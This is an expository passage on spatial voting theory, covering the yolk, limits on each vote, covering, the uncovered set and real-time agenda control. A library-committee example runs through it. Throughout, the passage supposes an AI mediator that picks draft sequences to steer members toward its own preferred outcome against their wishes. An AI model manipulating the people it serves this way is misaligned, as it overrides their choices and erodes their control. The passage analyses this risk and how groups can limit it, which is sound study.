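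Fiorina and Shepsle argue that equilibrium and disequilibrium are properties of models, and that researchers must find out separately whether a model describes real committees. They note that experimental committees that were free to cycle did not seem to behave as McKelvey's theorem might suggest. In response, Ferejohn, Fiorina and Packel modeled how hard it is to move from one option to another, not only whether a path exists. Such a model can predict that some outcomes are much more common than others, even when each of them would lose a majority vote to some other option.

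This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary committees wander all over the space, but it is less reassuring when a group's only proposer is looking for a path. Palfrey (2005), in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, points out that McKelvey's proof is constructive, so it contains a recipe that a clever agenda setter could use to manipulate a committee. A computer that knew the members' ideal points could do the simple calculations in the library example almost instantly.

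The members may not put up with this for long, however. Fiorina and Shepsle observe that people who lose under one set of rules can leave, introduce new alternatives or try to change the rules, all of which the theorem leaves out. After the third vote, A and C are both much further from what they want than they were at the start. Together they have enough votes to return to (1,1) or dismiss the mediator, if the rules allow a vote on either.

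## How far each vote can move the outcome

Feld and colleagues calculated how much further from the middle of the group a single vote can move the text, which gives a minimum number of votes for McKelvey's chain. That distance depends on how close the members' ideal points are to the symmetry required for an unbeaten option to exist. The result still assumes that voters are myopic and that the mediator knows exactly what they want.

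### The yolk

When a group has no unbeaten option, its median lines don't all meet at one point, but some points lie close to all of them. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line or, with three or more issues, the smallest ball that touches every median plane. Its center is a kind of median for several issues at once. Its radius, *r*, measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten option, and *r* is zero when the group has one.

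In the library committee, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle ABC. Its center is (1,1), the committee's original default, and its radius is 1. All three sides are median lines, so the yolk must touch all three. For any point inside the triangle, the distance to each side times the length of that side, added up over the three sides, equals 12, twice the triangle's area. The side lengths, 3, 4 and 5, also add up to 12, so the three distances cannot all be below 1. At (1,1) they all equal 1. Every other median line passes through one corner and between the other two, so it crosses this circle too. For any three voters, *r* is twice the area of their triangle divided by its perimeter.

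Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, give the yolk's radius a second meaning. They imagine a planner who knows each ideal point only to within a margin of error, and replaces a text only if the same majority would prefer the new one wherever their true ideal points lie within that margin. The radius is the smallest margin at which the planner would keep some text against every rival, and that text is the center of the yolk. A planner who could be wrong by one hour or £1,000 about each library member's ideal point would never replace (1,1).

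### The limit on one vote

A draft beats the current text only if it stops short of the text's mirror image across the median line perpendicular to the direction of the change. Suppose the text is at distance *d* from the center of the yolk. Reflection across that line preserves distances, so the mirror images of the text and the center are also *d* apart. The line passes within *r* of the center, so the center's mirror image is at most 2*r* from the center. The text's mirror image is therefore at most *d* + 2*r* from the center, and so is every draft that stops short of it.

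It follows that an option more than 2*r* further from the center than the default always loses. If each text that passes becomes the new default, the limit grows by 2*r* with every vote, and *k* votes cannot take the text beyond *d* + 2*kr*. The four-vote chain in the library committee started at the center, so *d* is 0, and *r* is 1. It came close to the limit every time:

| Vote | New text | Size of the change | Distance from the center | Limit |
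|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.2,2.6) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | (2.2,−2.6) | 5.20 | 3.79 | 4 |
| 3 | (5.99,2.46) | 6.32 | 5.20 | 6 |
| 4 | (−5.99,2.46) | 11.98 | 7.14 | 8 |

The limit uses only the yolk's position and size, so the mediator's true reach can be smaller. Feld and colleagues give the example of three voters whose ideal points form an equilateral triangle. The limit would allow the mediator to move from the center to a text almost 4*r* away in two votes, but getting there takes at least three.

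The limit also means that the chain moves very slowly when a group almost has an unbeaten option. Suppose C, instead of wanting exactly the opposite of B, wants three hours fewer and £1 for books, (−3, 0.001). The yolk's radius is then less than 0.0003, or about 29 pence of book money. Moving the text outwards by the equivalent of one hour would take about 1,750 votes, even if each vote moved it as far as possible.

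### Moving inwards and moving outwards

A mediator can bring a text back to the middle in far fewer votes than it needs to move one away. If the default is more than 2*r* from the center, the mediator can propose the center and win. From any default outside the yolk, it can reach some point inside in a single vote.

The mediator can reach any text closer to the center than the default in at most two votes. Feld and colleagues prove that when the default beats the target, there is a third text that beats the default and doesn't beat the target. In the library example, draft P is 1.12 from the center and draft Q is 1 from it, yet P beats Q. The mediator can still get from P to Q by first passing draft R with the votes of B and C, then replacing R with Q with the votes of A and C.

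Moving the text outwards takes larger and larger changes. A change of length *J* can add at most 2*rJ* to the square of the text's distance from the center. In the library's fourth vote, a change of almost 12 units raised the square from 27 to 51, but the distance rose by less than 2. The first vote had increased the distance slightly more with a change of only 2 units. To increase the distance by the full 2*r*, the mediator has to move the text straight through the center and out the other side. This takes a change of 2*d* + 2*r*, where *d* is the text's current distance from the center. If *d* is 20 and *r* is 1, that is a change of 42 units.

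Small steps in a constant outward direction don't work either. When *r* is 1 and the text is 2 units from the center, any draft that moves it in a direction within 60 degrees of straight outwards loses, however small the change. At 7.14 units, where the chain ended, this cutoff is 82 degrees, and it approaches 90 as the text moves further away. A limit on the size of each change would therefore hinder a mediator more the further out it had already taken the text.

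This makes a long outward chain fairly easy to notice. The members would see the text move from one extreme to another in growing swings, though a majority would support each one when they voted on it.

### If the default never changes

The limit grows with the number of votes only because each successful draft becomes the new default. A group can compare every draft with the original default and stop when one passes, or it can hold a final vote between the last successful draft and the original default, as parliaments normally do. Under both rules, the final text is at most *d* + 2*r* from the center, however many drafts the mediator tries, because it has to beat the original default.

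For a committee that starts at (1,1), therefore, no outcome can be more than 2 units away. The tips of the three petals in its win set are exactly 2 units from the center. With ten rounds and a changing default, the limit would be 20 units.

If the committee stops at the first draft that passes, it could end up with (1,−0.9), the £900 cut, even though all three members prefer (1,0). Under the rule with a last vote, it could still replace (1,−0.9) with (1,0) before comparing the result with the original default, but only if someone proposes (1,0), and the mediator might not.

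A fixed default gives little protection if it is bad. Suppose again that the library would lose four hours and £4,000 if no proposal passed. This default, (−4,−4), is 7.07 from the center, so the limit is 9.07. The mediator can nearly reach that limit with a single draft. B and C would both accept a text just short of (5.6,8.8), which is 9.06 from the center and gives the library almost £9,000 more for books. A group that wants protection from a fixed default should therefore choose one near the middle of its members' wishes.

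### Larger groups

All these limits are multiples of *r*, so they restrict the mediator only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of opinion. *Centripetal forces in spatial voting* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1988) shows that with two issues the yolk's radius is at most half that of any circle containing all the ideal points. It reaches half only when all the ideal points lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and no corner holds a majority of the voters. The library committee is not far from this worst case. The smallest circle around its three ideal points has a radius of 2.5, so *r* could be at most 1.25, and it is 1.

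They also prove that the yolk's radius is never larger than that of the smallest circle around the ideal points of some majority. Even a very small group is therefore well protected if most of its members nearly agree. If C wanted £500 for books instead of £3,000, A and C would be only 0.5 apart, and *r* would fall from 1 to 0.23. The mediator would then have little room to move the outcome, even if B wanted something quite different.

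New members often help keep the yolk small. If two people join and the line between their ideal points crosses the yolk, the new yolk is no larger than the old one. If the new members all join on the same side of the debate, they will usually shift the yolk, and it may become larger.

The effect of the number of members is easiest to see when their ideal points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. For an odd number of members, *n*, the yolk has the same center as the circle and a radius equal to the sine of 90/*n* degrees. The last column shows the fewest votes in which the limit would allow a mediator to get from the center to a text outside the circle.

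| Members | Radius of the yolk | Votes needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 21 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 101 | 0.016 | 33 |

Real groups are less regular, but computations and theory support the same conclusion. Koehler (1990), in *The size of the yolk*, computed yolks for committees of different sizes, including some with an even number of members, and found that they were small and central and shrank as membership grew. Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proved that if voters are a random sample from a population with a well-defined center, the yolk's radius tends to zero as the sample grows. A population has such a center if every line that misses the center has less than half of the population on the side away from it. Bell-shaped distributions and an even spread over a square both meet this condition.

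Size alone is not enough, because some populations have no such center. Tovey gives the example of a population divided equally among three camps at the corners of an equilateral triangle. However many voters it has, *r* stays near half the distance from the middle to each camp. Tovey thinks such patterns may occur in practice and mentions a triangular one that researchers observed in the US Congress of the 1960s.

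The proof also doesn't show that yolks shrink quickly. For 600 voters drawn uniformly from a square with sides of length 1, Tovey's formula puts the chance that *r* exceeds 0.2 below 0.0064 per cent. With 100 voters, the formula gives no useful limit. Tovey warns that the results don't hold for the small committees that "so often make real decisions".

A common shortcut for computing a group's yolk uses only the median lines that pass through two ideal points. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) shows that, with two issues and an odd number of voters, the true radius can be up to twice the computed radius, and the computed circle can be in the wrong place. With more issues or an even number of voters, the shortcut can understate the radius by any factor. The shortcut is exact for the library committee, but a larger group that relied on it could underestimate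 how far each vote can move the outcome.

A mediator can therefore lead groups of three to five most easily, unless most of their members already agree. In a group this small, the yolk can cover much of the area of disagreement, and two or three votes may be enough to move the text outside that area. With a hundred people whose views are spread around a common center, the mediator would need dozens of votes to do the same.

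### Proposals made without an aim

The limits apply whatever the drafter's goal, but they don't show where the text would tend to go if the drafter had none. *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models* (Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel, 1981) studies a process that draws each new proposal at random from the current text's win set, with every option in that set having some chance of selection. Each proposal passes, so the text never stops changing.

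They proved that the process nevertheless has a limiting distribution under majority rule with Euclidean preferences. After many votes, the probability of finding the text in any area settles at a fixed value. Most of the probability lies around the middle of the group, and it is more concentrated when the group is closer to having an unbeaten point. According to the 1988 paper by Feld and colleagues, the likely outcomes are within 4*r* of the yolk's center. The majority cycle still includes every option, but random proposals rarely take the text to the distant ones.

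This is because a text far from the center loses to almost every option closer to the center and to very few farther out. If *r* is 1 and the text is 20 units from the center, it loses to every option within 18 units of the center and to none beyond 22. If the drafter picks uniformly at random from the win set, at least 79 per cent of its proposals will be closer to the center than the current text, and most will be much closer.

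The proof has to show that occasional outward moves don't accumulate faster than the inward ones can undo them. *Methods for Comparison of Markov Processes by Stochastic Dominance* (Green, McKelvey and Packel, 1981) does this by comparing the voting process with a simpler random process on the whole numbers, built so that it tends to be at least as far out. The simpler process has a limiting distribution, so the voting process has one too, and the voting process's distribution is at least as concentrated.

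*A comparison of zero- and minimal-intelligence agendas in majority-rule voting models* (Brewer, Juybari and Moberly, 2024) calculates the long-run distribution of a text on a grid of 25,921 options, with three voters whose ideal points form a nearly equilateral triangle. If a drafter picks proposals at random from the whole grid, many of them fail, and the text is inside the triangle 67 per cent of the time. If the drafter instead picks at random from the current text and the options that would beat it, the text is inside the triangle 39 per cent of the time.

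The second drafter did worse although it took the voters' preferences into account. A text near the middle loses to few options, so most proposals drawn from the whole grid fail and the text stays in place. The second drafter skips the proposals that would fail, so it keeps replacing good texts. An AI mediator that predicts votes well and offers only drafts that will pass could do the same, even if it favors no outcome. Letting it stop when no draft is a clear improvement would reduce the problem.

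The theorem on random proposals does not apply to a mediator with an aim, because it requires that every option in the win set have a chance of selection, and such a mediator always picks the option that best suits its plan. In the library chain, all four drafts moved the text further out, although from the second vote on the mediator could have won with drafts closer to the center. With random proposals, the probabilities eventually stop changing as votes are added, but each further vote can extend the reach of a mediator with a target by up to 2*r*.

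## Voters who look ahead when the agenda is announced in advance

With myopic voters, every extra vote lets the mediator lead the majority further. This changes if the mediator must publish its whole list of drafts before the first vote and cannot alter it afterwards. Members can then work out where each vote would lead, and a committee that looks ahead would stop McKelvey's chain at the first step.

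### Reasoning back from the last vote

Forward-looking voters reason backward from the last vote. Nothing follows it, so everyone can vote for the text they prefer. Once voters know which text would win each possible last vote, they can treat the vote before it as a choice between two final outcomes, and so on back to the first vote.

Suppose the mediator announces the four drafts that took the library committee from (1,1) to (−5.95,2.45). In each row of the table, (1,1) is still the default when the vote takes place.

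| Vote | Draft | Final outcome if it passes | Final outcome if it fails | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.19,2.59) | (2.19,−2.58) | (1,1) | B |
| 2 | (2.19,−2.58) | (2.19,−2.58) | (1,1) | B |
| 3 | (5.96,2.45) | (−5.95,2.45) | (1,1) | nobody |
| 4 | (−5.95,2.45) | (−5.95,2.45) | (1,1) | nobody |

C's vote decides the result. C likes the first draft slightly better than (1,1) but votes against it because C can see that passing it would lead to a £2,580 cut in the book budget.

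Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found a quick way to solve any agenda of this kind in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, circulated in 1981 and published in 1984. Banks explains the method in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (1985). It starts a list with the draft that comes up last, then works backwards through the agenda, adding a text only if it beats every text already on the list. The last text added is the outcome. Here the list starts with the last draft, (−5.95,2.45). The third draft loses to it and is left off. The second draft beats it and is added. The first draft loses to the second and is left off. Finally, (1,1) beats both texts on the list, so it is the outcome.

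### What the mediator can still get

Voters who look ahead may still replace the default. Suppose the mediator announces two drafts instead: first (2,−2), two extra hours and a £2,000 cut in the book budget, and then (2,2.4), two extra hours and £2,400 more for books. In a straight vote, A and C would reject (2,−2) in favor of (1,1). But if they do that here, B and C will pass (2,2.4) in the second vote. If (2,−2) passes, A and B will keep it. The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is (2,−2) or (2,2.4), and A and B both prefer (2,−2), so it passes. A would much rather have (1,1) than either, but (1,1) would lose the second vote.

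The second draft has to come last because it is only a threat. If the voters were myopic, the mediator would instead need to pass (2,2.4) first and then replace it with (2,−2).

Shepsle and Weingast's main result on how far this trick can go uses a relation called covering. Option x covers option y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y. For example, the default (1,1) covers B's ideal point, (4,0). A and C both prefer (1,1) to (4,0). Every option that beats (1,1) also beats (4,0) with the votes of A and C, because all three petals of (1,1)'s win set lie within 3.41 of A and 4.13 of C, whereas (4,0) is 4 from A and 5 from C.

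They proved that with a fixed agenda and forward-looking voters, the setter can get only options that the default does not cover. The proof follows from the backward list:

1. Suppose the outcome is some text *z* and not the default. As the last text to join the list, *z* beats everything else on it.
2. The default failed to join, so some text on the list beats the default.
3. If that text is *z*, the default does not beat *z* and so cannot cover it.
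4. If it is another text, *w*, then *w* beats the default but loses to *z*. The default covers *z* only if everything that beats the default also beats *z*, so again it does not cover *z*.

The converse also holds, and the mediator never needs more than two votes. If *z* beats the default, the mediator proposes it alone. Otherwise, as Feld and colleagues show, there is a *w* that beats the default and loses to *z*, and the mediator announces *z* first and *w* second. The mediator can get (2,−2) but not (4,0), although both are 3.16 from the center of the yolk and only (4,0) is any voter's favorite.

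### A limit that does not grow with the number of votes

In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986), McKelvey derived a distance limit from covering. Any option that beats the default is less than 2*r* further from the yolk's center than the default is. A target 4*r* further out than the default is therefore more than 2*r* further out than any of these options, so it loses to all of them and the default covers it. If the default is at distance *d* from the center, the final text must be less than *d* + 4*r* from it, however many drafts the mediator lists. For myopic voters, the corresponding limit was *d* + 2*kr* after *k* votes, which grows without bound as *k* increases.

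The library committee starts at the center with *r* equal to 1, so the mediator cannot reach any point at a distance of 4 or more. Those points include the end of the four-vote chain, which is 7.1 away, and both distant targets that the mediator could reach when voters were myopic, (4,5) and (1,−3).

The committee may still end up close to the limit. By proposing (2.19,−2.58) and then (2.19,2.59), the mediator can lead it to a text 3.77 from the center. A bad default again loosens the limit, to 11.07 when the default is (−4,−4). A final vote between the resulting text and the original default, with its limit of *d* + 2*r*, protects the group better and works whether or not members look ahead.

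### The uncovered set and the Banks set

An option belongs to the uncovered set if no other option covers it. Miller proposed the set in 1980. He showed that it is never empty, lies inside the Pareto set, and shrinks to a single point if one option beats all the others (Bianco, Kam and colleagues 2017, *The uncovered set and its applications*). McKelvey's 1986 paper found that it also contains the outcomes of both two-candidate competition in a large electorate and free bargaining in a small committee. His distance argument applies here as well. The center of the yolk covers every option 4*r* or more away from it, so the uncovered set lies within 4*r* of that center.

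From a particular default, a mediator can sometimes get an outcome outside the uncovered set. Everyone on the library committee prefers (2,0) to (2,−2), so (2,0) covers (2,−2), and (2,−2) is not in the uncovered set. The mediator can still get (2,−2) because (2,0) is not on the agenda.

| Set | Options in it | In the library committee |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Those that no option beats | None |
| Pareto set | Those that cannot change without making somebody worse off | The triangle ABC |
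| Uncovered set | Those that no option covers | About 96 per cent of the triangle |
| Banks set | Those at the top of a Banks trajectory | The same as the uncovered set |
| Options the default does not cover | Those a setter can get if it picks the drafts | Includes (2,−2), outside the triangle, but not (4,0), a corner of it |

A Banks trajectory is a list of options in which each option beats all the earlier ones and no other option beats everything on the list. Banks proved that when the number of options is finite and all of them must be on the agenda, the last options of these lists are exactly the outcomes a setter can get from forward-looking voters by choosing the order. Miller had already found that every such outcome is uncovered, but the setter cannot always get every uncovered option. In one of Banks's examples, the setter can get only five of the six uncovered options. According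 to Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987), in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, the uncovered options are exactly the last options of Banks trajectories when there are three voters with Euclidean preferences. They conjectured that this is also true for larger groups, but had no proof.

In a mediated group, the outcome can depend on who can add drafts to the list. If any member could add (2,0) before voting starts, (2,−2) could not win in any order. The outcome would be (2,0) if that draft came between the mediator's two drafts, and (1,1) if it came last. Members can have this protection while the mediator keeps drafting, as long as they can add to the list.

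### A loose limit for three voters, a tight one for many

Shepsle and Weingast thought their result restrained a setter only loosely, so that the setter could usually get its favorite outcome or something near it. Feld and colleagues replied in 1989 that this reading rested on examples with three voters. With more voters, the yolk is usually smaller relative to the spread of opinion, so a limit of 4*r* is stricter.

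The library committee supports Shepsle and Weingast's view of small groups. The 1987 paper by Feld and colleagues shows how to draw the uncovered set for any three voters. If their ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the whole triangle is uncovered. In any other triangle, the set leaves out some area near each corner whose angle is below 60 degrees. For the library committee, it leaves out a small area near B and a tiny one near C, together about 4 per cent of the triangle. A mediator whose favorite lies in the remaining 96 per cent can reach it from any default in at most two votes, even though every voter looks ahead.

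The reply is stronger for larger groups. If members' ideal points are again evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with the default at its center, 4*r* is 2 for 3 members, 0.89 for 7 and 0.06 for 101. With 101 members, the mediator could therefore move the outcome by no more than about 6 per cent of the distance from the center to any member's ideal point. The uncovered set is also often smaller than McKelvey's circle. Feld and colleagues reduced the bound on it from 4*r* to 3.7*r*, and Miller examined many arrangements of ideal points by computer and found that it generally ends 2*r* to 2.5*r* from the center.

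Large groups split into camps are again an exception. With three tight camps at the corners of an equilateral triangle, nearly everything between the camps is uncovered, as it is with three voters. In Miller's example of two camps, with 218 voters in one and 217 in the other, the yolk is large and lies against the inner edge of the bigger camp. If one voter changed sides, the yolk would jump to the other camp. Looking ahead would limit how far the mediator could move the outcome from the default, but that limit is defined relative to the yolk's center, which one voter could move.

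### Dividing a fixed sum

The limit can fail almost completely when voters are deciding how to divide benefits. Epstein (1997), in *Uncovering some subtleties of the uncovered set*, calculated the uncovered set for voters who care only about their own share and found that it contains nearly the entire Pareto set. He concluded that the uncovered set may not be very useful as a general prediction.

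For example, A, B and C have £100 to divide, and all three understand the agenda. The default gives A nothing and B and C £50 each. The mediator's target gives A £98 and B and C £1 each. The mediator announces a vote on that division, followed by a vote on a second one that gives A £40, B nothing and C £60. If the default survives the first vote, A and C will pass the second division, and B will get nothing. B foresees this and therefore votes for the mediator's target, accepting £1 instead of the £50 in the default.

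Some budget questions are less bad than this. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* (2004) finds that both sets can be smaller than the set of all possible divisions, and sometimes very small, when a society divides a budget among regions, projects or individuals. The results depend on what people want from the budget, so looking ahead may not protect a group that is dividing money.

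### Computing the uncovered set

The uncovered set usually has no formula when there are more than three voters, and for some time researchers thought it impractical to compute. McKelvey had suggested a brute-force method in 1986, which was to lay a grid over the space and check whether each point beats every other point in one or two steps. Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened (2004), in *The Uncovered Set and the Limits of Legislative Action*, implemented this method with a program that first searches a coarse grid to find roughly where the set lies, then checks that area on finer grids.

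Moving one voter can greatly change the size of the uncovered set. It takes up about 64 per cent of the Pareto set in one five-voter example by Bianco and colleagues, and 18 per cent in another that differs only in one voter's position. A mediator that knew the members' ideal points could use the same kind of search to find out which outcomes it could reach from a given default. The members could also use it to check an agenda before agreeing to it. It would be more useful for them to calculate the set of options that their own default does not cover, since the uncovered set leaves out outcomes such as (2,−2) that a mediator can still reach.

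### What the members have to know

Members can reason backwards only if they know the whole agenda and which text would win a vote between any two on it. They don't need to know each other's exact ideal points, but the number of pairs to compare grows quickly as drafts are added. Four drafts and a default make 10 pairs, while 30 drafts and a default make 465. An AI mediator can easily produce 30 drafts, but few people would work through 465 hypothetical votes.

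The committee can lose this protection if even one member fails to look ahead. In the four-vote agenda, suppose A and B look ahead but C does not. B and C pass the first draft, A and B replace it with the second, and the committee ends up at (2.19,−2.58). C's distance from the text rises from 2.24 to 5.99. The same could happen if C looked ahead but was wrong about what A and B wanted.

The theory also assumes that members cannot make binding deals. When the mediator announces (2,−2) and then (2,2.4), A and C could agree to reject both drafts and keep (1,1), which each of them prefers to (2,−2). But once (2,−2) had failed, C would do slightly better by breaking the agreement and voting for (2,2.4). If A expects this, A will not agree to the deal. A group whose members trust each other, or vote openly and will meet again, might therefore resist the mediator better than the theorem suggests.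 Experiments with human agenda setters could show how well real committees resist.

The most important premise is that an agenda exists. If a mediator writes each draft after seeing the previous vote, members have no announced agenda to reason back from. Feld and colleagues conclude that voters can then do little but compare the two texts in front of them, which would bring back the limit of 2*kr*. That may be too pessimistic, since members who know what the mediator wants could try to predict its later drafts, though they would have no list that it has to follow.

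## A mediator that chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote

Members can look ahead without an announced list, provided they know what the mediator wants and how many rounds are left. In the last round, it will propose the text it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the default. From this, members can work out what will happen in the round before, and so on back to the present. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, the published version of their 2022 paper, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that a mediator this predictable is often stronger than one that can bind itself to a list. If a group decides three or more issues together, and there are enough rounds, the mediator without a list can almost always get exactly or very nearly what it wants.

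In Ali and colleagues' model, the setter has no vote, and everybody knows the number of rounds and everybody else's preferences. As before, each draft that passes becomes the new default. The setter can propose anything in any round but cannot make binding promises about later rounds. They call this real-time agenda control.

### Four options and three rounds

Their main example has three voters and four options:

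| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, the setter's last choice. Only y beats z, only x beats y, and w beats x. All three voters prefer z to w.

If the voters are myopic, the setter gets w by proposing y, then x, then w. A different pair of voters passes each draft.

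If the voters look ahead and the setter must announce a fixed agenda, the setter can get x but not w. To get x, it announces x first and y second. If x fails, y will beat z in the second vote, so the first vote is effectively a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 pass x. The setter cannot get w because z covers w, meaning that z beats w and so does y, the only option that beats z.

With real-time control, the setter gets w even though the voters look ahead. The table shows the final outcome for each default and number of rounds left.

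| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

With one round left, the setter proposes its favorite among the default and the options that beat it, which gives the first column of outcomes. Working backwards gives the other columns. With three rounds left and z as the default, the setter proposes y. If y passes, the final outcome will be w. If y fails, z will remain the default with two rounds left, and the final outcome will be x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they pass y. In the next two rounds they pass x and then w for the same reason.

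These three drafts also work on myopic voters, but here the same two voters pass all of them. Voter 1 votes for y in the first round and voter 3 votes for x in the second, although these are their last choices.

The voters all prefer z to w, but they can't simply keep z. If z were still the default in the last round, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with y. Voter 1 likes y least, and so has a reason to accept something else earlier.

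If the setter announced y, x and w in advance, the outcome would be y. After y passed, voters 2 and 3 would reject x because only w would remain, and w loses to y. With real-time control, rejecting x in the second round would not help voter 3, because the setter would propose x again in the third round and voters 1 and 2 would pass it. The setter's extra power comes from being able to choose a new draft after a defeat.

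The mediator could also propose w straight away. Voters 1 and 3 would pass it, since they would otherwise get x. The voters might therefore see only a single proposal, with no chain of drafts to make them suspicious, and it would pass even though they would all rather have kept the default.

### When the setter gets its favorite

In each round, the setter can propose its "favorite improvement", the option it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the default. If the setter likes none of those options better than the default, it leaves the default alone. Ali and colleagues prove that the final outcome with *T* rounds is the one reached by taking this step *T* times from the original default.

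A choice problem is manipulable if every option except the setter's favorite can be replaced by one that both the setter and a majority prefer. Suppose there are *N* options and nobody is indifferent between any two. With at least *N* − 1 rounds, the setter gets its favorite from every default if and only if the problem is manipulable. Each step either moves the outcome up the setter's ranking or leaves it unchanged, so the outcome stops changing after at most *N* − 1 steps. In a manipulable problem, it can stop only at the setter's favorite.

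When the options are points in a continuous space, the setter can get as close to its favorite as it likes, but getting closer may take more rounds. The proof divides the most the setter could gain in total by the smallest gain it is guaranteed in each round while it is still far from its goal, so a finite number of rounds is enough, though the number may be large.

If the problem is not manipulable, the setter can get stuck. In a second example by Ali and colleagues, x beats both w and z, and w beats y. Starting from z, a setter that chooses each proposal after the last vote gets x, however many rounds there are. If it instead announced a fixed agenda of w followed by y, it would get w, because a majority would accept w to avoid y. Without a fixed agenda, the voters know that the setter would propose x instead of y, so the threat of y fails. Making a mediator publish its drafts in advance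 can therefore increase its power.

The favorite-improvement strategy works whether all voters are myopic or all look ahead, so a mediator does not need to know which kind it faces. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when voters are only partly forward-looking, or when some look further ahead than others. The four-option example suggests that the outcome depends on which voters look ahead. Suppose exactly one voter is myopic and everybody else knows which one. With three or more rounds, the setter gets w if the myopic voter is voter 2, but only x if it is voter 3 and only y if it is voter 1. Voter 1 likes z best, so a myopic voter 1 votes against every draft while z is the default, which blocks the first step of the setter's plan.

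### How a mediator gets stuck on two issues

On one issue, the mediator can get stuck at any text between the median and its favorite. It can also get stuck when there are two issues. Suppose the library committee's default is (0,0), no change, and the mediator's favorite is (−3,−3), which means three fewer hours and £3,000 less for books. Member A's ideal point is (0,0), so A rejects every draft, and the mediator needs both B and C. B wants (4,0) and accepts only drafts with more hours, while C wants (0,3) and accepts only drafts with more money for books. Every draft that passes is further from (−3,−3) than the default is, so extra rounds do not help the mediator.

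If the default is (1,1), the mediator can get almost to (1,−1) or (−1,1) in one round and almost to (−1,−1) in two. More rounds get it no closer to its favorite, which is 2.83 units from (−1,−1). A fixed agenda would get it no closer either, but with myopic voters the mediator could reach (−3,−3) by McKelvey's chain.

Ali and colleagues note that a problem with two issues is never manipulable if the mediator's favorite outcome lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. With three members, a mediator whose favorite lies inside the triangle formed by those points can always reach it. On two issues, looking ahead can therefore protect a committee from a mediator with extreme aims, but it doesn't stop a more moderate one from getting exactly the compromise it wants.

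### Why a third issue restores the mediator's power

With three or more issues and Euclidean preferences, the problem is almost always manipulable. With three issues, it is manipulable whenever no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in the same plane. Ideal points drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability 1.

The proof finds an improvement on any text *x* other than the mediator's favorite, *m*, in two steps.

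1. Take the plane through *x* at right angles to the line from *x* to *m*. Each voter has a favorite point in this plane, the one nearest to that voter's ideal point, while the mediator's favorite point in it is *x* itself. Draw a line in the plane through *x* and some voter's favorite point. At most one other voter's favorite point can be on this line, because a third would put three voters' ideal points in the same plane as *m*. With *n* voters, at least (*n* − 1)/2 of the favorite points are therefore on one side of the line. A short move to that side, tilted slightly towards the first voter's point, pleases all of these voters and the first voter too, which makes a majority.
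2. This sideways move costs the mediator very little. If *m* is 4 units away, a sideways move of 0.1 takes the text only about 0.00125 further from it. The voters' gains are roughly proportional to the length of the move, while the mediator's loss is proportional to its square. If the move is short enough, the mediator can therefore add a tiny step towards *m* that more than makes up for its loss without using up the voters' gains.

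With two issues, the first step can fail because all sideways moves lie on a single line, at right angles to the direction of *m*. If the median voter's favorite point on that line is *x*, no sideways move wins a majority. This happens in the library example at (0,0), where A is the median voter.

Suppose the library's text also covers money for computers. The default is no new money, which A and the mediator prefer, but B and C would each like £2,000. With computer money in thousands of pounds as the third coordinate, B's ideal point is now (4,0,2), C's is (0,3,2) and the mediator's is (−3,−3,0). The mediator can propose (−0.1,−0.1,0.5), which cuts opening time by six minutes and the book budget by £100 but adds £500 for computers. B, C and the mediator all prefer this to the default, although the mediator doesn't want the computers.

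The table shows how close the mediator can get to its favorite with different numbers of rounds, if everyone looks ahead. The last column gives the remaining distance.

| Rounds | Final text: hours, books, computers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 4.24 |
| 1 | (−0.35, −0.47, 1.09) | 3.82 |
| 2 | (−1.07, −0.15, 0.61) | 3.49 |
| 3 | (−0.80, −0.95, 0.07) | 3.01 |
| 4 | (−0.98, −1.19, 0.81) | 2.83 |

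With seven rounds, the distance falls to 2.34. According to the theorem, with enough rounds the mediator can get as close as it likes to (−3,−3,0), and B and C then lose the money for computers as well. A mediator therefore has a reason to add an issue to the text even if the default on that issue already suits it.

The theorem holds even when members nearly agree. With real-time control and at least three issues, the mediator eventually gets its favorite outcome, even if that is far from anything the members want. Under a fixed agenda, forward-looking members who nearly agree can instead hold the outcome close to the default. Near-agreement does slow a mediator with real-time control, though. Adding a round either leaves the outcome unchanged or replaces it with one that a majority prefers, so the limit of 2*r* per round, where *r* is the radius of the yolk, still applies. In a large group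 with a small yolk, the mediator may need more rounds than members would tolerate.

Ali and colleagues also cite a related result by John Duggan and Zizhen Ma. For a broad class of smooth preferences over four or more issues, there is typically no text at which a setter would be stuck, except possibly at the edge of the space.

### Dividing money

The mediator needs far fewer rounds when the group is dividing something. Suppose A, B and C would get £50, £30 and £20 by default, and the mediator wants all £100 for its own project. In each round it can take one member's whole share, because it needs only the other two members' votes. It gets £50 for the project with one round, £80 with two and £100 with three.

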